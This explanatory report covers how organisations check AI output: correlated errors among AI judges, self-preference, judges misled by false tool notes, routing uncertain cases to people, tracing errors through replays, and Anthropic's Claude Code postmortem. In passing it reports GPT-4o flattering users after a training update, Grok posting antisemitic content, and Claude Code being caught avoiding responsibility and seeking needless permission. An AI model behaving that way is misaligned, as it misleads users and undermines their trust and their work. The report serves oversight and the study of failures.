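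Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, and the pattern suggests that newer ones may share more of their errors. The results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) are consistent with this. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right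 on 98.4% of the questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. The models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the formula statisticians use for clustered samples gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, the panel was also worth about two votes in a different task, choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that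 ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither a different model family nor a different style of instruction removed the shared errors.

In the study of how judges go wrong, however, the errors of three leading 2026 models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One reason may be that the models differed in strictness. A strict judge errs mostly by flagging good work and a lenient one by passing bad work, so their errors fall on different outputs. Low overlap of this kind would not show that one judge catches mistakes the other misses, which is what an organisation needs from a second check.

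*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers caught in 30 pieces of software work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer and not from mixing models. Even the best combination missed more than 40% of the errors. The paper is a preprint, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

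A check that works differently may add more than another model of the same kind. *Theoria* (2026) compared three methods of verifying reasoning that differed in structure, such as judging each step separately. At least one method erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. The sample is small, but the principle is sensible. A second judge reading the same outdated policy will make the same mistake as the first, while a program that checks the policy's date will not. A person may also be a more useful second check than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

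To measure what any second check adds, the insurer can take the labelled errors that the first check missed and count how many the second one catches. The second check's overall detection rate doesn't measure this.

### Judges that favour their own work or trust their tools

A model that judges its own output may accept an error for the same reason it made it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models it tested favoured their own outputs, some strongly and others, such as GPT-4o, only slightly.

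*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) disputes part of this. It found no detectable preference for a model's own text in the results of an earlier study, which had reported that models favour AI-written text over human writing. Both findings can be true, because accepting a wrong answer is different from preferring a piece of writing. If models mainly favour AI-written text whichever model wrote it, using a different company's model as the judge won't remove that bias. Using a different model is still a reasonable precaution against the judge repeating its own errors, as long as the other model is at least as capable.

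Many AI judges also receive the results of other programs, such as a citation checker or a tool that scans code for security flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied whether models notice when such a tool is wrong. They gave models code, some of it with a real security flaw, along with notes that supposedly came from a scanning tool. Some of the notes were false, which a model could discover by reading the code.

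False assurances, notes claiming that the code contained a safety check when it did not, lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False alarms, notes claiming that an existing check was missing, never significantly lowered accuracy. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked that model to verify each claim, it refuted about three quarters of each kind. It could therefore identify most of the false assurances, but it usually didn't check them unless asked. Similarly, people who rely on automation tend to miss problems it doesn't flag because they don't check for them.

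Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. One rewording of the notes raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the code that Liu and Gao had used to choose it, but by only about 8 points on new code, a gain that could be due to chance. Having the model verify the tool's claims in a separate step, then showing it which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On new code, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

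These experiments concerned only code, but the same thing could plausibly happen with the insurer's judge. If the judge is told that every citation in a letter has passed a check, it may stop checking whether the cited clause supports the letter. The insurer could withhold the result until the judge has given its own verdict, and it should certainly test the judge by sometimes telling it that a check passed when it did not.

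### Sending uncertain cases to people

If clerks can't read every letter, the judge can send them only the letters with low confidence scores. To get a score for each letter, the program can prompt the model for one, or repeat the same question several times and measure how often the answer changes. People then use labelled letters to check whether, for example, 95% of the verdicts scored at 95% are correct.

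The threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes weighing these costs for software that moderates online content. Suppose a review costs the insurer £4 and a wrong letter costs it £100 on average. If reviews always catch errors, the insurer should review any letter with more than a 4% chance of being wrong, because 0.04 × £100 is £4. If clerks catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 5%.

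A single threshold ignores differences between letters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and how long that would take. A letter refusing a large claim may deserve review even at a 1% risk of error, while one that is probably wrong may not be worth sending to a clerk who lacks the document needed to correct it.

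Conformal methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The insurer might want at least 90% of wrong letters to reach a clerk. It collects 99 letters known to be wrong, sorts them from lowest to highest confidence score, and sets the threshold at the 90th score. Clerks then review every letter at or below that score. The next wrong letter is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions among the other 99, and 90 of those positions are at or below the threshold, so its chance of reaching a clerk is at least 90%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses a related method for choosing the best of several answers. The judge first produces a shortlist that very probably includes the answer people would prefer. It then picks one if a second test shows the choice is reliable enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to someone else.

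The guarantee covers only the chance that a wrong letter reaches a clerk. If she catches 80% of the errors she sees, the check and the clerk together may catch as few as 72% of wrong letters. The guarantee is also an average over all wrong letters, so nearly all the wrong letters about burst pipes could still get through. It holds only while new letters resemble the 99 old ones, so the insurer needs a new set of letters after a hard frost or a change of model.

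Errors with high confidence scores cause more trouble. Suppose the software consistently misreads one clause, so that 20 of the 99 wrong letters score above 99%. The 90th score is then among those 20. The guarantee still holds, but only because the threshold is so high that clerks must read nearly every letter, including thousands of correct ones. If the insurer lowers the threshold to save time, it loses the guarantee, and the errors that get through are the ones with the highest scores.

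Measuring confidence by agreement between models doesn't solve this. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, but on none of 530 mathematics problems. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If only disagreements had gone to people, they would have had to read the other 681 items and would still have missed those 29 errors. The insurer can't count on another model to settle the uncertain cases either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models the same evidence about the same claims, and the models often declined to decide on the same ones.

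### AI flags for food-benefit payments

The US food-benefit programme SNAP shows what combining these methods might achieve on a large scale. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, which could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of choosing which cases staff should recheck before the state pays.

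In the first method, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI system reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third, staff check all the AI's flags first, then search cases without flags in order of risk. Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start at or above 6%. The table shows how many of them each method brings below 6%, depending on which errors the AI can detect.

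| | Main assumptions | AI detects fewer types of error | AI detects more types of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking alone | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| Both combined | 26 | 25 | 27 |

Where both methods reached the target, risk ranking alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination. Chohlas-Wood based this comparison on real records of past errors, but he assumed the AI's performance rather than running a system. He assumed that an AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be right. He also assumed that staff would need five minutes to check a flag and would correct 80% of the real errors, while an ordinary search of one part of a file would take ten minutes and succeed half the time.

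Much of the saving follows from these assumptions, under which staff spend eight minutes on flags for each error they correct. An ordinary search takes 20 minutes per corrected error even if every part of a file they search contains an error, and 200 minutes if one part in ten does. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, the combination remained cheaper in most places, but its advantage changed a good deal. Risk ranking typically cost 2.8 times as much as the combination when ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, and 14 times as much when each search took 20 minutes instead of ten. Chohlas-Wood considers it an open question whether an AI can find these errors reliably enough.

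Cases without flags can still contain errors because the AI checks only the file. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, nothing in the file contradicts her stated income, and even a perfect reader would miss the error. This is largely why AI flags alone left eight jurisdictions at or above the 6% limit. A flag can also draw attention away from other errors in the same case. In the combined method, staff checked only the flagged discrepancies in flagged cases, which helped keep the District of Columbia above the limit. When Chohlas-Wood let staff search the rest of those cases too, all 27 jurisdictions got below the limit, usually at a higher cost.

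Searching the riskiest unflagged cases finds errors efficiently, but it can't show how many remain, because those cases are not typical of the rest. A state needs a random sample to estimate that number. SNAP already has one, since state auditors draw households at random each month, interview them again and collect new information about their circumstances. Without those audits, Chohlas-Wood would have had no record of the errors that case files don't reveal, and no way to estimate how many an AI would miss.

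The insurer needs the same protection. Its judge flags 960 of the month's 8,000 letters. If it still catches 80% of errors, it misses about 130 among the other 7,040 letters, and a random sample of 400 of those should contain about seven errors. If people find 20, the judge is probably missing around 40% of all errors instead of 20%, which they couldn't have learned by checking only the flagged letters.

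## Tracing an error to how the system was configured or run

The insurer's checkers can correct a wrong letter when they find one, but the system will probably repeat the mistake unless someone finds out why it happened. The usual method, which comes from software engineering, is to run the case again with one thing changed and see whether the error goes away. This is harder with a language model, because it may answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next.

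The procedure has seven steps:

1. Preserve the trace, which is the stored record of the run, before anyone changes or deletes part of it.
2. Confirm the error by comparing the output with its source and the agreed standard.
3. Replay the case several times with nothing changed, and count how often the error returns.
4. List everything that has changed since the system last handled such cases correctly.
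5. Alter one of those things at a time, and replay the case just as often.
6. Undo the suspected cause and confirm that the error goes away. Then put the cause back in a test copy and confirm that the error returns.
7. Add the case to the test set, the fixed questions that the organisation runs after every change.

One correct run after a change to the system prompt doesn't show that the change fixed the error. If the error appeared in only half of all runs before the change, a useless change would pass a single-run test half the time. Yet people under pressure tend to respond to a complaint by immediately adding a line that tells the model to be careful, running the case once, and reporting the problem as solved if the answer is correct.

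### What a trace must contain

Nobody can replay a run that nobody recorded. For one of the insurer's letters, the trace should contain:

- the customer's request and any earlier messages
- the whole system prompt, as the model received it
- the text of every document that retrieval supplied, with its version and its place in the search results
- every call to a tool, and the result
- any plans or drafts the system produced along the way
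- the exact version of each model and of the software around it
- the settings, such as the limit on length and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers)
- the time of each step, and any experiment the request was part of
- the final output, and whatever the reviewer changed

Recording a document's text is more useful than recording its file name, because someone may replace the file before the customer complains. The trace also has to include which model was used at each step, since a system may use several. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it passed tasks to a smaller and cheaper model more often than they expected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). They could see this only in the tool's most detailed logs. When an agent takes dozens of steps, the investigator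 also has to work out which step went wrong.

Some of the record may be out of the customer's reach. In June 2026, the programmer McCanna looked for the model's reasoning in his own Claude Code logs and found a coded signature of about 600 characters, with no readable text. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (McCanna, 2026) explains that the signature holds the reasoning in encrypted form and that Anthropic keeps the key. Customers ordinarily get a summary. McCanna could still record inputs, outputs and actions, which are enough to replay a case, but he warns against promising anyone a full audit trail.

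Traces also contain customers' personal details, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. A customer may not discover that a letter from March was wrong until after a flood in November, so deleting traces after 30 days would make many errors impossible to investigate.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Most systems pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model gives "covers" a probability of 70% and "excludes" 30%, about three in ten replies to the same customer will say her policy excludes the damage.

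An operator can turn sampling off, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the answers may still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn, but 101 from 0.4 + 0.4 + 100. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the software picks, and everything after that token may differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same question 1,000 times with sampling turned off.

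The system may also have changed between the two requests. A developer can release a new version of a model under the same name, and an integrator can edit the system prompt. The deployer may learn of such changes only from its customers, unless a contract entitles it to notice. Companies also test changes on some users first, so two people who send the same request on the same day may be using different systems.

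An investigator has to look for a change in how often the error occurs. If an error appears in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 replays will all be correct, and she needs 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing error rates before and after a change also takes many runs. Suppose a case goes wrong in 6 of 20 runs before a change and 2 of 20 afterwards. If the change did nothing, a gap at least that large would still occur nearly a quarter of the time. With 60 errors in 200 runs before and 20 in 200 afterwards, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

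### A wrong letter about a burst pipe

Suppose a customer was away for 40 days when a pipe burst, and her insurer's letter says she isn't covered because the house was empty for more than 30 days. She complains, and a clerk confirms the error by checking the current policy booklet, which allows 60 days. The trace shows that retrieval supplied last year's booklet, which had a 30-day limit. Someone had also edited the system prompt two weeks earlier, so there are at least two possible causes. The investigators replay the case 20 times in each of five versions.

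| What the investigators change | Wrong replies in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Restore the earlier system prompt | 17 |
| Use a newer model | 19 |
| Supply the current booklet | 1 |
| Put the old booklet back | 18 |

The old booklet caused the error. The model mostly read it correctly, so a better model would not have helped. In the two unchanged runs that came out right, the model might have declined to answer because of the date on the booklet.

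In all these runs, the investigators supply the booklet themselves and don't let the system search again. If they had left retrieval on and someone had cleaned up the files since March, the error would have disappeared from every version, and they might have credited whichever change they were testing with fixing it.

The investigators still have to explain why the system found the old booklet. The list of changes shows that a contractor moved the insurer's files on 2 March and uploaded the old booklets along with the new ones, and the search doesn't filter by date. In a test copy, the investigators run 50 stored questions about burst pipes. The search returns an old booklet for 31 of them, and for none after they remove the old booklets. They can now search the traces for every letter that relied on an old booklet, including those nobody has complained about.

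One of the 20 replies was wrong even with the current booklet. The true rate of such errors could be from about 1% to 24%, so the insurer needs more runs to learn whether it has a second problem. It should also add the case to its test set with a limit on the number of wrong replies, because a single correct run would prove little.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. For example, an instruction to always give a definite answer might do little harm while the booklets are current but a lot once they are out of date. If no single change makes a difference, the investigators can test pairs, but ten changes make 45 pairs, so they would start with the most likely ones. When there are many changes and probably only one cause, it is faster to undo half of them at once, see whether the error persists, and keep halving, which takes four rounds for sixteen changes.

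### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code, a widely used Anthropic product, lets the company's models read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. From early March 2026, users complained that it had become careless or forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problem to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
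|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Limit on answer length in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

None of them altered the models' weights. Other companies' software that used the models directly, without Claude Code, was unaffected, which narrowed the search to Anthropic's own product software.

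Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. At medium effort, it was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks in the company's tests. Users could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most left it at medium. After more complaints, the company restored the high default and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

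The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each turn the model can see why it made its earlier edits. It also temporarily stores recent input in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the system must process the whole conversation again. To shorten such conversations, Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working while losing the record of its reasons. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

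The length limit came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The new line in the system prompt was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

The complaints looked like evidence of one general decline because each change affected different users at different times. Someone who always worked at high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who left sessions idle, such as over a long lunch break, might have had trouble from 26 March. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so an investigator would not have found a single start date or a single fix.

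### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss of intelligence in the case of reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind. InfoQ is therefore slightly wrong to write that the tests and the staff's own use of the product caught none of the three problems.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran a new session without a pause would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are routine for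 some customers. The programmer Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave its AI code reviewer the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. This suggests that the reviewer needs more context. But Anthropic had picked changes it knew were faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would wrongly flag sound code.

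The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests on each version, a technique called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew it at once. With many tests, one may well show a small drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also says the limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in a different prompt might have shown no drop.

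A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of programming tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. Detecting that drop four times in five would take nearly 4,000 tasks for each prompt, or fewer if the same tasks are used for both. The test set must also include the kind of work the change harms.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to continue the ablations. More of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have. After a waiting period, it will gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual release also helps engineers trace errors, because they can compare error rates on the same day between users who have the new version and users who still have the old one.

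### What a customer found in her own logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published her own investigation three weeks before the postmortem. Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer. She analysed 6,852 session files, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude Code was no longer fit for complex engineering.

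The most detailed account of her figures is vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, an unsigned blog post. Until 12 February, the model read 6.6 files for every file it edited. The figure fell to 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, and to 2.0 later in March. A colleague had written a script that caught the model trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission. The script recorded none of these attempts before 8 March and 173 in the next 17 days. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* also reports a rise from zero to about ten a day.

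These counts made a vague complaint specific, but they don't fit the postmortem's dates very well. Most of the fall in reading came in the period that began on 13 February, and 19 of that period's 23 days had passed before the default effort changed. The script made all 173 of its catches before the deletion bug existed. Of Anthropic's three causes, only the lower default effort could explain those catches, but Laurenzo said that no effort setting had helped with this behaviour. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported "align closely" with the three causes, which seems right for the kinds of symptom but not for their timing.

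A change on 9 February, when Anthropic began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think at each turn, may also have contributed. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, later acknowledged that the model was thinking too little on some turns, according to vibecodehq. The postmortem doesn't mention this. Laurenzo's own work may also have changed, since her team had greatly increased the number of sessions it ran at once. The number of files read per edit is an indirect measure, because a small correction may need little reading. Claude itself generated the report, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out.

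The length of the model's reasoning was harder to measure, because Anthropic had started to hide the text in March. Laurenzo estimated it from the length of the signatures, which had correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.97) in 7,146 cases where she had both. By this estimate, reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds by late February. Cherny replied that hiding the text did not affect the reasoning itself, and that the text's absence from local files could mislead anyone analyzing them. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Laurenzo asked Anthropic to disclose how many reasoning tokens each request used, which would have made the estimate unnecessary.

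*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary written before the postmortem, argues that such logs matter more than any benchmark for holding a company to account. It notes that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal performance when Laurenzo published. Her logs showed a change that the benchmark had missed, but they couldn't establish its cause, because only Anthropic could undo changes on its own servers and see whether the behaviour returned to normal.

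### Critics of the delay

Anthropic says it began investigating in early March, but the reports were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Critics object mainly to what it told users in the meantime. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Some customers said they felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic denied lacking transparency and pointed to the technical causes it had documented.

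Vibecodehq reports that when someone asked Cherny in April whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said there was none. If this was around his first reply on 6 April, the deletion bug had been active for 11 days. He may well have been sincere, since the company had not yet traced the bug, but his answer shows that knowing of no cause is weak evidence that none exists until someone has reproduced the problem.

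The difficulty of tracing doesn't excuse the whole delay. The lower default effort lasted longest, at 34 days, and Anthropic knew about that change because it had announced it inside the product. Anthropic could have tested the complaint by restoring high effort for a random half of users and comparing their feedback with that of the other half.

Many users suspected that the company was trying to save computing power. The suspicion is reasonable, since less reasoning and shorter answers do save it. The deletion bug, however, probably increased computing use because it made the cache less useful. Anthropic says it never degrades its models intentionally. Replays can show how a change affected the answers, but not why the company made it.

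Some of the other evidence in the dispute was weaker than it looked. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Two older Claude models had done so in 51% and 50%, so the tests provide almost no evidence of a decline in the spring. InfoQ describes a user who found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. He wrote a workaround that addressed five problems at once, and his results improved. Nobody can tell which of the five changes helped, although InfoQ treats the improvement as confirmation that the length limit did harm.

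### Postmortems from serving, training and prompts

Anthropic's earlier *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, described faults in the servers that ran its models. Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a fault in the software that prepares code for the chips sometimes made the system pick the wrong token. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread the load. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted. The company's tests missed the decline partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem.

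*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces a fault in GPT-4o to its training. An update released on 25 April 2025 caused the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update included several training changes, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company's tests and a small user trial looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery. The company first edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then went back to the previous model.

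xAI blamed the system prompt for several episodes involving its chatbot Grok in 2025. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It then published Grok's prompts, so outsiders could at least compare versions. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct and another to match the tone of the posts it answered. Like Anthropic later, it said it had found the harmful lines through ablation.

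Users who saw only the answers could not have told these causes apart, but the remedies differ. A company can withdraw a prompt within minutes, while a fault from training may require going back to an older model. All these accounts come from the companies that made the mistakes, and outsiders could repeat very few of the replays. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for explaining why their own tests had failed, since the explanations were embarrassing and the affected users could not have discovered the reasons themselves.

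### Failures in models that people run themselves

Postmortems cover the few failures that a company chooses to explain. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a broader sample of 705 failures that users had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. All involved three families of open models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen), which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Two researchers independently classified each report by symptom and cause and agreed very closely.

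Most of the failures (61%) were crashes, which no one would mistake for a correct answer. In another 239 cases, the system ran but behaved incorrectly, nearly always by producing bad text. The table lists the causes of all failures and of those 239.

| Cause | All failures | Incorrect behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software and hardware | 320 (45%) | 69 (29%) |
| Users' settings and use | 181 (26%) | 70 (29%) |
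| Defects in the program code | 101 (14%) | 63 (26%) |
| Damaged files and reduced numerical precision | 83 (12%) | 37 (15%) |
| Unknown | 20 (3%) | 0 |
| Total | 705 | 239 |

The symptom can help narrow down the cause. The most common cause of crashes was a mismatch between versions of different programs. Defects in the code that splits text into tokens, or that marks where a message begins and ends, caused only 10 crashes but 41 cases of incorrect behaviour. In one case, an update to this code was incompatible with the software that served the model, so the output was malformed.

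Yu and colleagues conclude that users' main difficulty lies in the software and settings around a model rather than in flaws of the model itself. The numbers support this for getting a model to run at all, but they are much weaker evidence about plausible errors like the one in the insurer's letter, because few people would file a fault report when a fluent answer gives 30 days instead of 60. The most common complaint about text was that it was meaningless, followed by complaints that it repeated itself.

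The classification also has no category for a model that works as built but has learned something false, though it has categories for defects in the code and for damaged files. The researchers still assigned a cause to all 239 cases of incorrect behaviour. They worked from users' reports and the discussions below them and didn't replay the failures, so their close agreement shows that they read the reports in the same way but doesn't confirm each diagnosis. The data end in April 2025, nearly two thirds of the reports concern Qwen, and none concern the closed commercial models that many organisations use. Customers of those models never see the serving software, so the developer has to find faults of the kind Anthropic had in 2025.

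### Findings that stop too early

Investigations often end with the finding that "the model hallucinated". This usually just restates the error, without identifying the conditions under which it occurs or what would make it rarer. For the letter about the burst pipe, the finding would also be false, because the model had accurately reported a real booklet. An insurer that accepted this finding might have paid for a better model and still sent out the same wrong letters.

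"The prompt was bad" identifies something people can change, but a complete finding also includes which line did the harm and how much. For Claude Code, the complete finding was that one instruction, together with other recent changes to the prompt, lowered results on one test by 3%, and that the company's usual tests were too narrow to detect the drop. Anyone who knew only that the prompt was bad would have rewritten it and then checked the new version with the same narrow tests. Grok's old instructions explain why the trouble began when it did, but its training probably contributed too, since another model might not have responded to the same instructions by praising Hitler.

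Sometimes the model is the cause. If the insurer supplies the current booklet, simplifies the prompt and checks the settings, but the model still gives the wrong number of days in 15% of runs and another model does so in 1%, the error probably comes from the model. The insurer should then record which version fails, on which kind of question and how often. It can't repair the weights, but it can change models or have a clerk check that number in every letter.

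An investigation can also fail to find the cause, because the trace is incomplete or the error does not recur in 200 replays. The insurer should then record the cause as unknown and keep the case in its test set. People tend to stop looking for the cause once a guess has been recorded as a finding.

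## Finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong

The insurer's wrong letter about the burst pipe came from one request and one reply, so the investigators had only a few things to change. An AI agent that handles a whole claim may take dozens of steps, each building on the ones before. If it misreads a figure early, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still pay the wrong amount. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently. An early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

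Failure attribution means identifying which agent made the mistake that caused a multi-step run to fail, and at which step. The agent matters because many systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools.

### A run with seven steps

Suppose the insurer uses six agents to settle a claim for water damage. The repair bill is £4,200. The policy's excess, the part of the loss that the customer pays, is £250 for most claims and £500 for water damage.

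| Step | Agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the repair bill and the excess |
| 2 | Reader | Finds the repair bill of £4,200 |
| 3 | Reader | Reports an excess of £250 |
| 4 | Calculator | Subtracts £250 from £4,200 and gets £3,950 |
| 5 | Checker | Repeats the subtraction and approves the figure without opening the policy |
| 6 | Writer | Drafts a letter promising £3,950 |
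| 7 | Payer | Tries to pay £3,950, but the payment system refuses the amount |

The failure appears as an error message at step 7 of the trace, but the payer only did what the earlier steps led it to do. The mistake began at step 3, when the reader picked the wrong excess. The right payment was £3,700.

Researchers define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 3, although the checker could also have saved the run at step 5 by opening the policy.

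Researchers test a failure attribution method by giving it failed runs and comparing its answers with experts' answers. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. A method that named step 2 would have the right agent but the wrong step, while one that named step 7 would have both wrong.

After an AI agent makes an early mistake, its later steps start from bad information. Their error messages and repeated attempts to recover can look worse than the mistake itself, so it is easy to blame a later step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent clicked on the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant web page and spent the following steps trying to get back.

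### The 2025 starting point

The field's usual benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, software assembled the team of agents automatically. The other 58, which average 29 steps, come from systems that people designed by hand. Three experts labelled the failures. They sometimes disagreed at first, but each run ended up with one responsible agent and one decisive step.

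The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, which is barely better than chance. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking a step at random was right in about 13% of runs overall, with about 16% for the short runs and 6% for the long ones.

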